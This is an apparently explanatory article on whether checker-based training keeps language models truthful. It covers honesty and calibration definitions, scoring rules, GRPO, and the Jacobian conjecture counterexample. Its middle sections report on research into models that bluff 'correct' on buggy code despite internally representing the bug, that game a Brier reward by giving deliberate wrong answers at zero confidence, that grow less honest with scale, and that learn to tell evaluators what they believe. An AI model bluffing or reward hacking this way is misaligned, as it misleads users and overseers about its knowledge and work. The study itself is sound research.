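# Can real-world feedback keep language models truthful? The evidence by domain

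## What it means to check a model's claims against the world

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers first train the network to predict text that people wrote, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They make factual claims in fields from arithmetic to oncology, and some of those claims are false. A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

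The way to check a claim, and the time it takes, differ greatly between fields. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, rejects a faulty proof in seconds. A forecast can't be checked until the date it concerns. Testing a claim that a drug works may require a trial lasting months, and some claims are never tested. Proof assistants, test suites, document searches, resolved events and human raters are all *checkers*, meaning processes outside the model that return a verdict on what it wrote. Training on those verdicts could make a model's statements true more often, or it could just make them more likely to pass the check. People easily confuse these outcomes, partly because they use "honest" for several different properties.

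### Truthful, honest, calibrated

A model's statement is *truthful* if it is true of the world, and *honest* if it matches what the model internally represents as true. The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. Suppose a model internally represents the rate as 9% and gives that figure whenever someone asks neutrally, but writes 11.4% when the user hints at that figure. The 11.4% answer is truthful but dishonest. If the model had still answered 9% after the hint, it would have been honest but wrong.

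In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) defined a truthful system as one that states S only if S is true, and an honest system as one that states S only if it believes S. They preferred truthfulness as a public standard because an outsider can test it without a theory of what belief means for a neural network. They also noted that if training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood, which they called "strategic delusion". A system that states nothing meets both definitions, so neither standard is very useful without some measure of how often the system answers.

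A test of honesty needs an estimate of what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. It then compares that answer with the one the model gives when the prompt makes the truth unwelcome. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. The method still matters because it shows that scores on factual knowledge can rise while honesty falls.

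*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, so it is a property of a set of statements, not of a single one. If a model attaches "95% sure" to the poverty figure and to 99 other claims, and 70 of the hundred are right, the model is overconfident, even though the poverty figure was true and sincerely stated. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates confidence, the probability that one specific answer is correct, from uncertainty, the spread of belief over all possible answers. Researchers can ask the model for a number, or sample many answers and count how often the same meaning comes back. These two methods can give different results. For example, a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will repeat the figure correctly but fail to produce heads at that rate.

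*Abstention*, or declining to answer, is also distinct from calibration. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), Claude-4.5-Haiku declined more often than any other model but its calibration was unremarkable, while GPT-5.4-mini answered nearly everything and ranked second on calibration.

### Scoring a stated probability

When a model gives a probability, "right or wrong" is too coarse a verdict. Let $p$ be the stated probability of an event, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *Brier score* is

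$$(p-y)^2,$$

and lower is better. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened: $\ln p$ if the event occurs, $\ln(1-p)$ if it does not. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to an event that does not happen, its Brier score is 0.81 and its log score is −2.30. A forecast of 0.6 would have scored 0.36 and −0.92, and a forecast of 0.99 would have scored 0.98 and −4.61. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the log penalty grows without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty.

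Both are *proper scoring rules*: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. For the Brier score the proof is short. If the forecaster believes the probability is $q$ and reports $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2,$$

whose derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the minimum lies at $p=q$. A forecaster who believes 0.6 and says 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24. Saying 0.9 instead raises the expectation to 0.33.

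*Expected calibration error* (ECE) works on a batch. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 70 are right, and 50 answers with 0.6 confidence, of which 30 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps weighted by the number of answers in each group, is 0.13.

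ECE is easy to interpret but a poor target for optimisation. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has an ECE near zero, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. ECE can even reward misreporting. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) defines a calibration measure as truthful only if reporting the real probability minimises its expected value, whatever process generates the outcomes. ECE fails that test with only two events. Suppose the first is a fair coin toss, forecast at 0.5, and the second is something the forecaster knows cannot happen. If the coin lands heads, an honest forecast of 0 for the second event gives an ECE of 0.25. A dishonest forecast of 0.5 lowers the ECE to zero, because the bin then contains one event that happened and one that didn't. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that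 a model is reporting its real probability estimates, and should be accompanied by a Brier or log score.

### How a verdict changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a checker gives it a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in high-reward answers more probable. The reward does not include an explanation of why an answer scored well.

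In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, replaced that network with a *verifiable reward*, a function that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise.

A widely used algorithm for the adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question it samples a group of answers, 64 in the original work, and scores every one. It then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

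$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Answers that score above the average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. Suppose two answers out of eight are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the rewards don't make any answer more or less likely.

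In the basic version every token in an answer receives the same advantage. A false aside in the middle of a correct solution therefore gets the same reinforcement as the solution. The checker saw only the final number, and the training can be no more discerning than the checker. (A reward that pays the same for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer also favours guessing.)

Feedback can act during training, while the model is answering, or after release. While the model is answering, software can run the code it wrote or open the link it cited, and the model can revise its answer before the user sees it. This corrects one answer without changing the weights. After release, a user may abandon a product, or a court may sanction somebody for a false statement. Evans and colleagues proposed bodies that would rule on disputed AI statements and certify whole systems. They would hold developers or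 users responsible for falsehoods that a contemporary system should have recognised, but would not punish errors that came from misleading sources. These consequences affect the model only indirectly, through what people decide to build or buy.

### What makes a check easy

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, began from the observation that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. Wei's law, which also circulates as the "verifier's rule", holds that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do the task, in direct proportion. Five conditions make a task verifiable:

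1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Graded reward: the check can rank solutions as better or worse, beyond passing or failing them.

Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives a shorter list from the same point of view: a model needs an environment that it can restart, that allows many attempts, and that rewards each attempt automatically.

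Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. This is suggestive, but the sample is filtered because, as Wei also points out, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would have struggled to become popular. We therefore don't know how well models do on tasks that nobody could turn into a benchmark. The rule is also about solving tasks, so it leaves open whether a model that has learned to find correct answers also describes its own certainty correctly, or tells the truth in a neighboring field.

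### Claims that are hard to check

Some checks take a lot of work. Verifying every statement in an essay, for example, can take longer than writing it. Preparation can reduce the work, since an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a programmer with good test cases doesn't have to read the code line by line. According to *LLM verification* (2025), checking takes little effort when human judgement is itself the standard, as with whether a paragraph reads well, and much more when the standard is a fact about the world.

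Other claims can be checked only after a delay. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test on a general population. Elections and pending court cases also take time to resolve, but their outcomes are public and the model doesn't influence them. *Future-as-Label* (2026) treats such events as verifiable rewards that arrive late. The outcome tests the model's forecast but not the reasons the model gave for it.

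Noise is harder to reason about because its effect depends heavily on whether the errors are random. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions, using language models as graders. One cheap grader, Gemma 4 26B, cost 45 cents per thousand medical tasks, against $133 for one of the reference graders. Across the three fields, models trained with it scored, on average, within about one point in a hundred of those trained with the best grader tested. Very weak graders did harm, and one left the smallest model well below where it had started. So Wei's fourth condition looks like a matter of degree. But language models also judged the final results, and no patient or client was involved, so the study would not reveal a blind spot shared by all the graders.

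*K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a set of open models, describes practice tasks on which every attempt had failed. The leading cause of false failures was that the reference solution and the checker derived the answer in the same way and shared the same mistake, so the checker rejected every correct answer. Unlike random errors, which tend to average out over thousands of samples, a consistent error persists. Under GRPO, an answer that happened to match the mistake would score above the rest of its group and be reinforced.

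Other claims are disputed because people do not agree on what would count as right. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task non-verifiable when its criteria are subjective, as with beauty or creativity, and notes that the reward must then come from preferences or another model's evaluation. A model can still be trained on such a reward, but the reward measures only agreement with the raters.

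The last group is claims about things the checker cannot observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers can check its answers about rain, but they have no record of sunshine, so they cannot base rewards on whether its answers about sunshine are true. The paper proves that honesty learned on rain need not carry over to sunshine. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, a fully capable system will learn to say what the evaluator would believe. Even if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training based only on behaviour may still produce such a system instead of an honest one. The theorem does not estimate how often this happens in practice.

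A claim that can't be checked today can change groups if a new instrument or published dataset makes it checkable. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle confirmed it by telescope in September 1846.

### Should the reward come from people or from the world?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton argue that relying on human raters limits what a model can learn. When an expert scores a model's advice before anyone has acted on it, the reward rests on what they call "human prejudgement", and the model cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They want *grounded* rewards, which come from the environment after the action, such as resting heart rate for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, or measured carbon dioxide for a system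 working on the climate. People can supply grounded signals too, for example by reporting how a cake tasted rather than predicting it from the recipe. Silver and Sutton add that a model trained on expert answers from a thousand years ago might have explained physics in theistic terms, and that only experiment moved people past such explanations.

Silver and Sutton's argument is strong as a case for discovery but weaker as a case for truthfulness. If a user's heart rate falls, the advice may have worked or something else may have lowered it, and the explanation that came with the advice remains untested. They also list sales, visits and likes as available signals. These are real events, but Evans and colleagues had warned four years earlier that training on clicks could produce falsehoods optimised to attract them. Silver and Sutton propose letting users steer which signals count and correcting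 the mixture as complaints come in, which brings back human judgement in the choice of signals.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as machine output becomes cheaper to produce, the human capacity to check it becomes the scarce resource and may limit how much use anyone gets from AI.

These are all hypotheses, and they make different predictions. If Wei's rule applies to telling the truth as well as to solving tasks, models should be most reliable where checks are fast and exact, and less reliable as checks become slower or noisier. If Silver and Sutton are right, a model trained on outcomes should beat one trained on expert ratings in the same field, and the gap should be wider where the experts are often mistaken. If Catalini and colleagues are right, unchecked errors will accumulate wherever checking costs more than the person relying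 on the answer is willing to pay, however capable the model is.

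## When a reward favours truth, guessing or bluffing

Someone has to decide how many points each of a checker's verdicts earns. This choice matters most when a model is unsure. Even with a perfect checker, badly chosen points can train a model to guess or to decline every question.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a network trained only to predict text will produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Such a network can also be used to sort statements into valid and invalid, by checking whether the probability it assigns to each one exceeds a cut-off. The sorting often fails where no pattern separates the true from the false, as with strangers' birthdays. If false statements far outnumber true ones and the model meets a weak form of calibration, its rate of false output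 is at least about twice its rate of sorting errors. For arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a national capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

Later training could remove these errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model whose best answer has a probability $q$ of being right expects $q$ points from answering and zero from abstaining. Since $q$ is always above zero, answering always has the higher expected score, even if the model is guessing a birthday with a one-in-365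 chance of being right. Of ten widely used benchmarks that they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade chat responses on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions an abstention could well score lower than an answer with factual errors.

Their remedy is to write a confidence target $t$ into the question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns zero. The expected score from answering is then

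$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q>t$. With $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 at this point, which is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.) Take a model that believes its answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading it expects 0.6 points from guessing. Under the penalty it expects $0.6-0.4\times 3=-0.6$, so it does better to abstain.

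Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams and statistics, but telling the test-taker the rule in advance is new. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini first, even though it made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini stopped declining and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

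The same team also tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. With no stated scoring rule, this lowered accuracy for all four models, including GPT-5, which fell from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated penalty of 1 per error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three improved as well. A developer who looks only at accuracy therefore has a reason to reject a safeguard that improves scores when errors carry a stated penalty.

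However, telling a model the penalty did not make it cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than always answering "I don't know". These experiments also tested only prompts, and neither paper trains a model on the proposed scoring. The claim that leaderboards cause hallucination to persist is based on a plausible account of what developers optimise for rather than on an experiment.

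### When the checker can confirm only one of two verdicts

Kalai's threshold applies to a belief, $q$, that no outsider can observe. In some tasks the relevant number is a success rate that a checker can measure. Suppose a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it can supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and a checker can confirm the failure by running the function. If it answers "correct", no number of passed tests can confirm that the function has no bugs.

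Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a reward that gives $b$ points for answering "correct", even if the program is buggy. Answering "buggy" earns $r$ points with a working counterexample and nothing with a failed one. On a buggy program, bluffing with "correct" therefore always earns $b$, while attempting a counterexample earns $pr$ on average, where $p$ is the probability that the counterexample works.

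GRPO, the training algorithm that compares each answer with the rest of its group, turns these payments into a direction. Take $n$ answers to one buggy program, of which $k$ bluff and $n-k$ attempt a counterexample. The group's expected average reward is $(kb+(n-k)pr)/n$. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of answer gives

$$A_{\text{bluff}}=\frac{n-k}{n}\,(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{k}{n}\,(pr-b).$$

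The two advantages always have opposite signs. In any group that contains both kinds of answer, training reinforces whichever kind pays more on average, so the baseline prediction is that honesty survives when

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

Let $p=0.7$ and $b=1$. If $r=1$, the ratio is 0.7. In a group of eight split evenly, each bluff has an expected advantage of +0.15 and each attempt −0.15, so the model learns to bluff. If $r=2$, the ratio is 1.4, the advantages become −0.2 and +0.2, and the model learns to look for bugs. The break-even payment is $1/0.7$, or about 1.43. (This version of GRPO leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation. Including it moves the threshold.)

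"Honesty" here is the share of buggy programs that the model labels buggy, so it measures how often the model's verdict on those programs is correct. We would need separate evidence to tell whether a model that labels a buggy program "correct" is also being dishonest, in the sense of contradicting what it internally represents.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, for 30 to 200 training steps. For the code task, they altered a single spot in the reference solutions to short Python exercises. Most of their runs instead used a logic puzzle that asked whether a particular goal could be derived from given facts and if-then rules. A checker can confirm either answer, since a proof shows that the goal is derivable and a complete list of everything derivable shows that it isn't. A reward given only for confirmed answers kept the models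 at least 90% honest. The researchers then also rewarded an unproved "derivable", to make it equivalent to "correct" in the code task.

They also included an abstention task on grade-school mathematics, which brought the total to seven combinations of model and task. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as honesty of 20% or less. Both code models collapsed at a ratio of 0.95 and stayed honest at 2, but the gap between those ratios is wide, and most of the ratios tested on either side of it were run only once.

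### Why honesty dips before it recovers

At a ratio of 1.25, the baseline predicts that honesty should rise from the start. Instead, one of the code models went from labelling 66% of buggy programs correctly to labelling none correctly, and had recovered only to 39% when training stopped.

The baseline leaves out the correct programs, which are also in the training set. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and each update that reinforces it also makes the model likelier to say "correct" about buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term $\kappa$ for this spillover. To a first approximation, a training step raises honesty only when $\tilde p\,r$ is greater than $(1+\kappa)\,b$, where

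$$\kappa=\frac{s\,c}{b}\cdot\frac{W_o}{W_t}.$$

Let $h$ be the probability that the model labels a given program "buggy". $W_t$ is the sum of $h(1-h)$ over the buggy programs, and $W_o$ is the same sum over the correct ones. A program adds most when the two verdicts are equally likely, and nothing once the verdict is always the same. The quantity $c$ is the number of points deducted for a wrong verdict on a correct program, and $s$ measures how far an update on a correct program shifts the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. $\tilde p$ is the success rate $p$ with extra weight on the programs where the model's verdict still varies.

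With the values measured for the code models, $pr/b$ had to exceed about 2.1 for honesty to rise immediately. As the model settles on calling correct programs "correct", $W_o$ shrinks, $\kappa$ falls towards zero, and the baseline comparison then determines whether honesty rises. This explains the fall and slow recovery at 1.25. In another run, the researchers removed the correct programs from training. The initial fall disappeared, and the model flagged 92% of buggy programs by step 10, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But by step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy.

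### The race, the lottery and the ceiling

The success rate $p$ also changes during training. When $p$ is just below the threshold $b/r$, bluffing earns more reward on average at first, so attempts become rarer. But the checker rewards only the attempts that work, so the remaining attempts improve. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, in which honesty recovers if $p$ rises past $b/r$ before the attempts disappear.

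All four runs on the easier logic task won it at a ratio of 0.95. Honesty fell as low as 6% in one of them, but $p$ rose from 0.77 to about 0.87 and the runs ended between 68% and 85% honest. At 0.93, one of two runs survived, and at 0.80 every run collapsed. A model can win only in a narrow range of ratios, and within that range the outcome of a single run depends largely on chance.

To find out whether the check itself mattered, the researchers compared it with a lottery that gave an honest verdict the reward $r$ at random, with probability equal to the model's starting success rate. The average reward was therefore the same at the beginning, but better attempts did not increase it. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed, while five of the checked runs survived and two ended in between. This is the paper's most persuasive experiment, because it separates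 the effect of a real check from that of a generous reward and because the researchers recorded one of their predictions in advance. For a harder logic task at a ratio of 0.92, they gave each checked run a 4–13% chance of recovering, but expected it to stay more honest than the lottery runs. None of the three checked runs recovered, but they ended 20–47% honest, against 0.2% or less under the lottery.

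When $r$, the relative reward for the verdict that a checker can confirm, exceeds a certain ceiling, models wrongly report bugs in correct programs. The researchers had estimated that ceiling at about 2.2. At a ratio of 3, the two code models flagged 93% and 87% of buggy programs, but called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, the figures for correct programs barely changed from their levels before training.

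The race suggests a "generous, then cut" schedule. A developer first trains with $pr/b$ above 1 and the checker on, until the model's success rate $p$ is high enough to keep the ratio above 1 at a lower reward. The developer then lowers the reward. On the harder logic task, the generous phase raised $p$ from 0.66 to 0.77. Three runs at the lower reward then ended 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for models trained at that reward from the start. All three runs began from the same generously trained model, so the result needs repeating.

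A collapsed model may have forgotten how to solve the puzzles, or it may be bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, before reinforcement learning began and then left it unchanged. In ten collapsed models, the probe still scored a random derivable puzzle above a random underivable one 92–99% of the time. The models' activations therefore still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle even though the models answered "derivable" to nearly everything, which rules out simple forgetting. The result is weaker evidence about what the models believed, because the scores had also drifted. With its original cut-off, the probe classed 55–98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, in line with the models' false answers. The researchers ran this analysis only on the easier logic task, so nobody knows whether a code model that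 calls everything correct still represents the bugs.

### Paying for "I don't know"

When a reward pays for abstention, "I don't know" becomes the answer with guaranteed pay, and collapse means claiming ignorance of things the model could have got right. Bottman and Oblomkov's abstention task used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for an error. Adding $\lambda$ to every payment changes nothing in GRPO, since the group's average rises by the same amount, so this is the earlier problem with $b=\lambda$ and $r=1+\lambda$. The threshold falls at

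$$\lambda=\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is Kalai's penalty with the model's average success rate in place of the confidence target. For this model $p$ was 0.701, which puts the threshold at 2.34.

At penalties of about 0.6 and 1.9, the trained models declined 1–3% of problems, much as before training. At about 2.9, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.75, the model still answered 94% because its accuracy had risen above 0.75 by then. At about 9.4, a target of 0.90, both runs declined at least 99% of problems, including every problem the starting model had solved in all eight attempts.

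A test-taker following Kalai's rule would have answered those. The rule applies to each question separately, but the small model learned something closer to a single policy for the whole exam. At the 2.9 penalty it did discriminate a little, declining 11% of the problems it had previously solved five times or fewer out of eight, and 1% of the others.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, while the reward for "I don't know" varied between experiments. The table shows the percentages of correct, wrong and declined answers after training.

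| Payment for "I don't know" | Granite 3.3 (2B): correct / wrong / declined | Qwen 3 (4B): correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison fits these numbers surprisingly well. Before training, when the models could say "I don't know", Granite was right on 48% of the questions it answered and Qwen on 71%. For Granite, the ratio $pr/b$ is therefore 1.28 when the reward for "I don't know" is −0.25, 0.96 when it is 0, and 0.74 when it is 0.3. Granite stops answering as the ratio drops below 1. For Qwen, the ratio is still 1.09 at the highest reward. The agreement could be partly luck, since the test set had only about 100 questions.

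At that highest reward, 82% of the answers Qwen gave were right, up from 71%. But it answered only 48% of all questions correctly, down from 65%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person who asked.

On competition mathematics, Granite did not learn to abstain. Before training, it said "I don't know" on 0.03% of problems. GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes, and at that rate about one in 400 groups of eight answers would contain an abstention. Errors still fell from 54% to 34% because the model got better at mathematics.

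Jha and colleagues then tried teaching the model to abstain before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the reference answers. After reinforcement learning, the model was right on 35% of problems, wrong on 26%, and declined 39%. Replacing only the answers to questions the model had got wrong did worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong, even though random replacement trains the model to profess ignorance regardless of what it knows. The researchers attribute the worse result to the number of replacements, since that method turned about 60% of the answers into "I don't know" and the model never recovered.

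### Paying for a stated confidence

A developer can also ask a model for an answer and its confidence in that answer, $c$, and reward both. If the reward is based on the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, the model receives $-(1-c)^2$ for a correct answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. The model can then easily guarantee the highest possible reward, zero, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

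Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on this reward. Its accuracy fell below 0.1% on every dataset for which they report it. This is a case of *reward hacking*, earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A proper scoring rule makes it worthwhile to report the right probability for a given answer, but it has no bearing on which answer the model gives. (With a forecast of an election the trick fails, because the model can't choose the outcome.)

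The repair is to add a point for being correct. Damani and colleagues proposed this combination, known as RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which pays

$$1-(1-c)^2\ \text{ if right},\qquad -c^2\ \text{ if wrong}.$$

Under RLCR, a model that has a chance $p$ of being right and reports $c=p$ has an expected reward of $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model always does better by trying to answer correctly. That result depends on the relative weight of the correctness reward and the Brier penalty. If the penalty counts double, the expected reward becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. When $p=0.3$, an honest attempt then earns −0.12 on average, compared with 0.09 under RLCR, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

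Tan and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a reading task with some of the source passages removed. Trained on correctness alone, the model answered 63% of easy questions, 43% of medium ones and 21% of hard ones correctly. RLCR's reward gave almost the same results, at 63%, 42% and 20%. With the double penalty, accuracy fell to 53%, 23% and 10%. The relative loss was greatest on the hard questions, where the reward most favours giving up. A reward that added a point for correctness to the log score did worse still, at 20%, 6% and 2%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero under both of these hackable rewards, and some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

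But on another mathematics set the double penalty did almost no damage, so a developer who tested only on that set would have thought the reward was fine.

An answer of "Unknown" with zero confidence is not false and is perfectly calibrated, but the user doesn't get the answer that the model could have given. If an evaluation measures only calibration, this failure counts as a success, which is a good reason to report accuracy as well.

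RLCR and Kalai's penalty turn out to be closely related. Imagine that the confidence target $t$ is unknown when the model answers, and that low targets are likelier than high ones, with density $2(1-t)$. Stating a confidence $c$ amounts to agreeing to answer at every target below $c$ and to abstain at every target above it. Averaging Kalai's scores over the targets gives

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-c)^2,\qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-c^2,$$

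which are RLCR's two payments. Tan and colleagues prove a general version. Any non-negative, continuous weighting of the targets yields a reward that never favours a deliberate error, as long as the integrals converge. The weighting decides whether overconfidence or underconfidence costs more.

The effect on calibration was roughly what the theory predicts. Training on correctness alone left the model the most overconfident, while RLCR's reward left it well calibrated on the mathematics set where the researchers plotted the results. Two other small models showed the same ordering, except where one of them often failed to follow the answer format. But removing the incentive to cheat doesn't guarantee that training goes well. In theory, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores also removes that incentive, yet it reached only 33%, 23% and 29% on the easy, medium and hard problems of the difficult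 mathematics set, compared with 53%, 39% and 42% for training on correctness alone.

All of these experiments relied on an answer key, and a model trained this way learns how often it will match the key. If the key has mistakes, or if its writers share a bias, the model's stated confidence will be wrong by the same amount.

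## Training with exact checkers in mathematics and code

Answer keys, proof assistants and test suites are the most exact checkers that developers use in training. They give fast, repeatable results, so mathematics and programming come closer than other fields to meeting Wei's conditions for easy verification. Checking should therefore be most likely to make models truthful in these two fields, although each checker tests for something narrower than truth.

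### What a proof assistant certifies

A user of a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language. A small core program then checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems.

The core program checks the proof, but not whether the formal statement matches what the person meant. Lean, for example, defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement "a − b + b = a for all natural numbers a and b" looks true but is false in Lean, because 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. A mistranslation can also turn a hard question into an easy one, and a model can then produce a valid proof that doesn't answer the original question. Somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the original question, and no exact checker exists for that.

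Sometimes the comparison is easy. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of n complex numbers and return another list of n. A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its partial derivatives, is nonzero wherever the map has an inverse nearby. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The announcement was a casual post on X, as Monash Lens reported in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. With $u=1+xy$, the map is

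$$F(x,y,z)=\bigl(u^3z+y^2u(4+3xy),\;\; y+3xu^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\;\; 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\bigr).$$

Two calculations that can be done by hand refute the conjecture in three dimensions. Expanding the determinant gives −2 at every point. $F$ also sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't have an inverse. At the second point, for example, $u=-1/2$ and the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

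The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. Finding the map is much harder, because about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must all be zero, while a general polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thought that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it. Mathematicians later worked out a geometric explanation, but they didn't need it to confirm that the counterexample was correct.

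Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map in Isabelle. Much of their work went into showing that the formal statement matches its ordinary meaning. They proved that the entries in their formal determinant are the map's partial derivatives, defined what it means for a polynomial map to have an inverse, and proved that this map has none. They also extended the counterexample to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. Their proof doesn't cover two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open. AI helped write the proofs, but this doesn't weaken the result because Isabelle checked the final version.

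### What answer keys and test suites leave open

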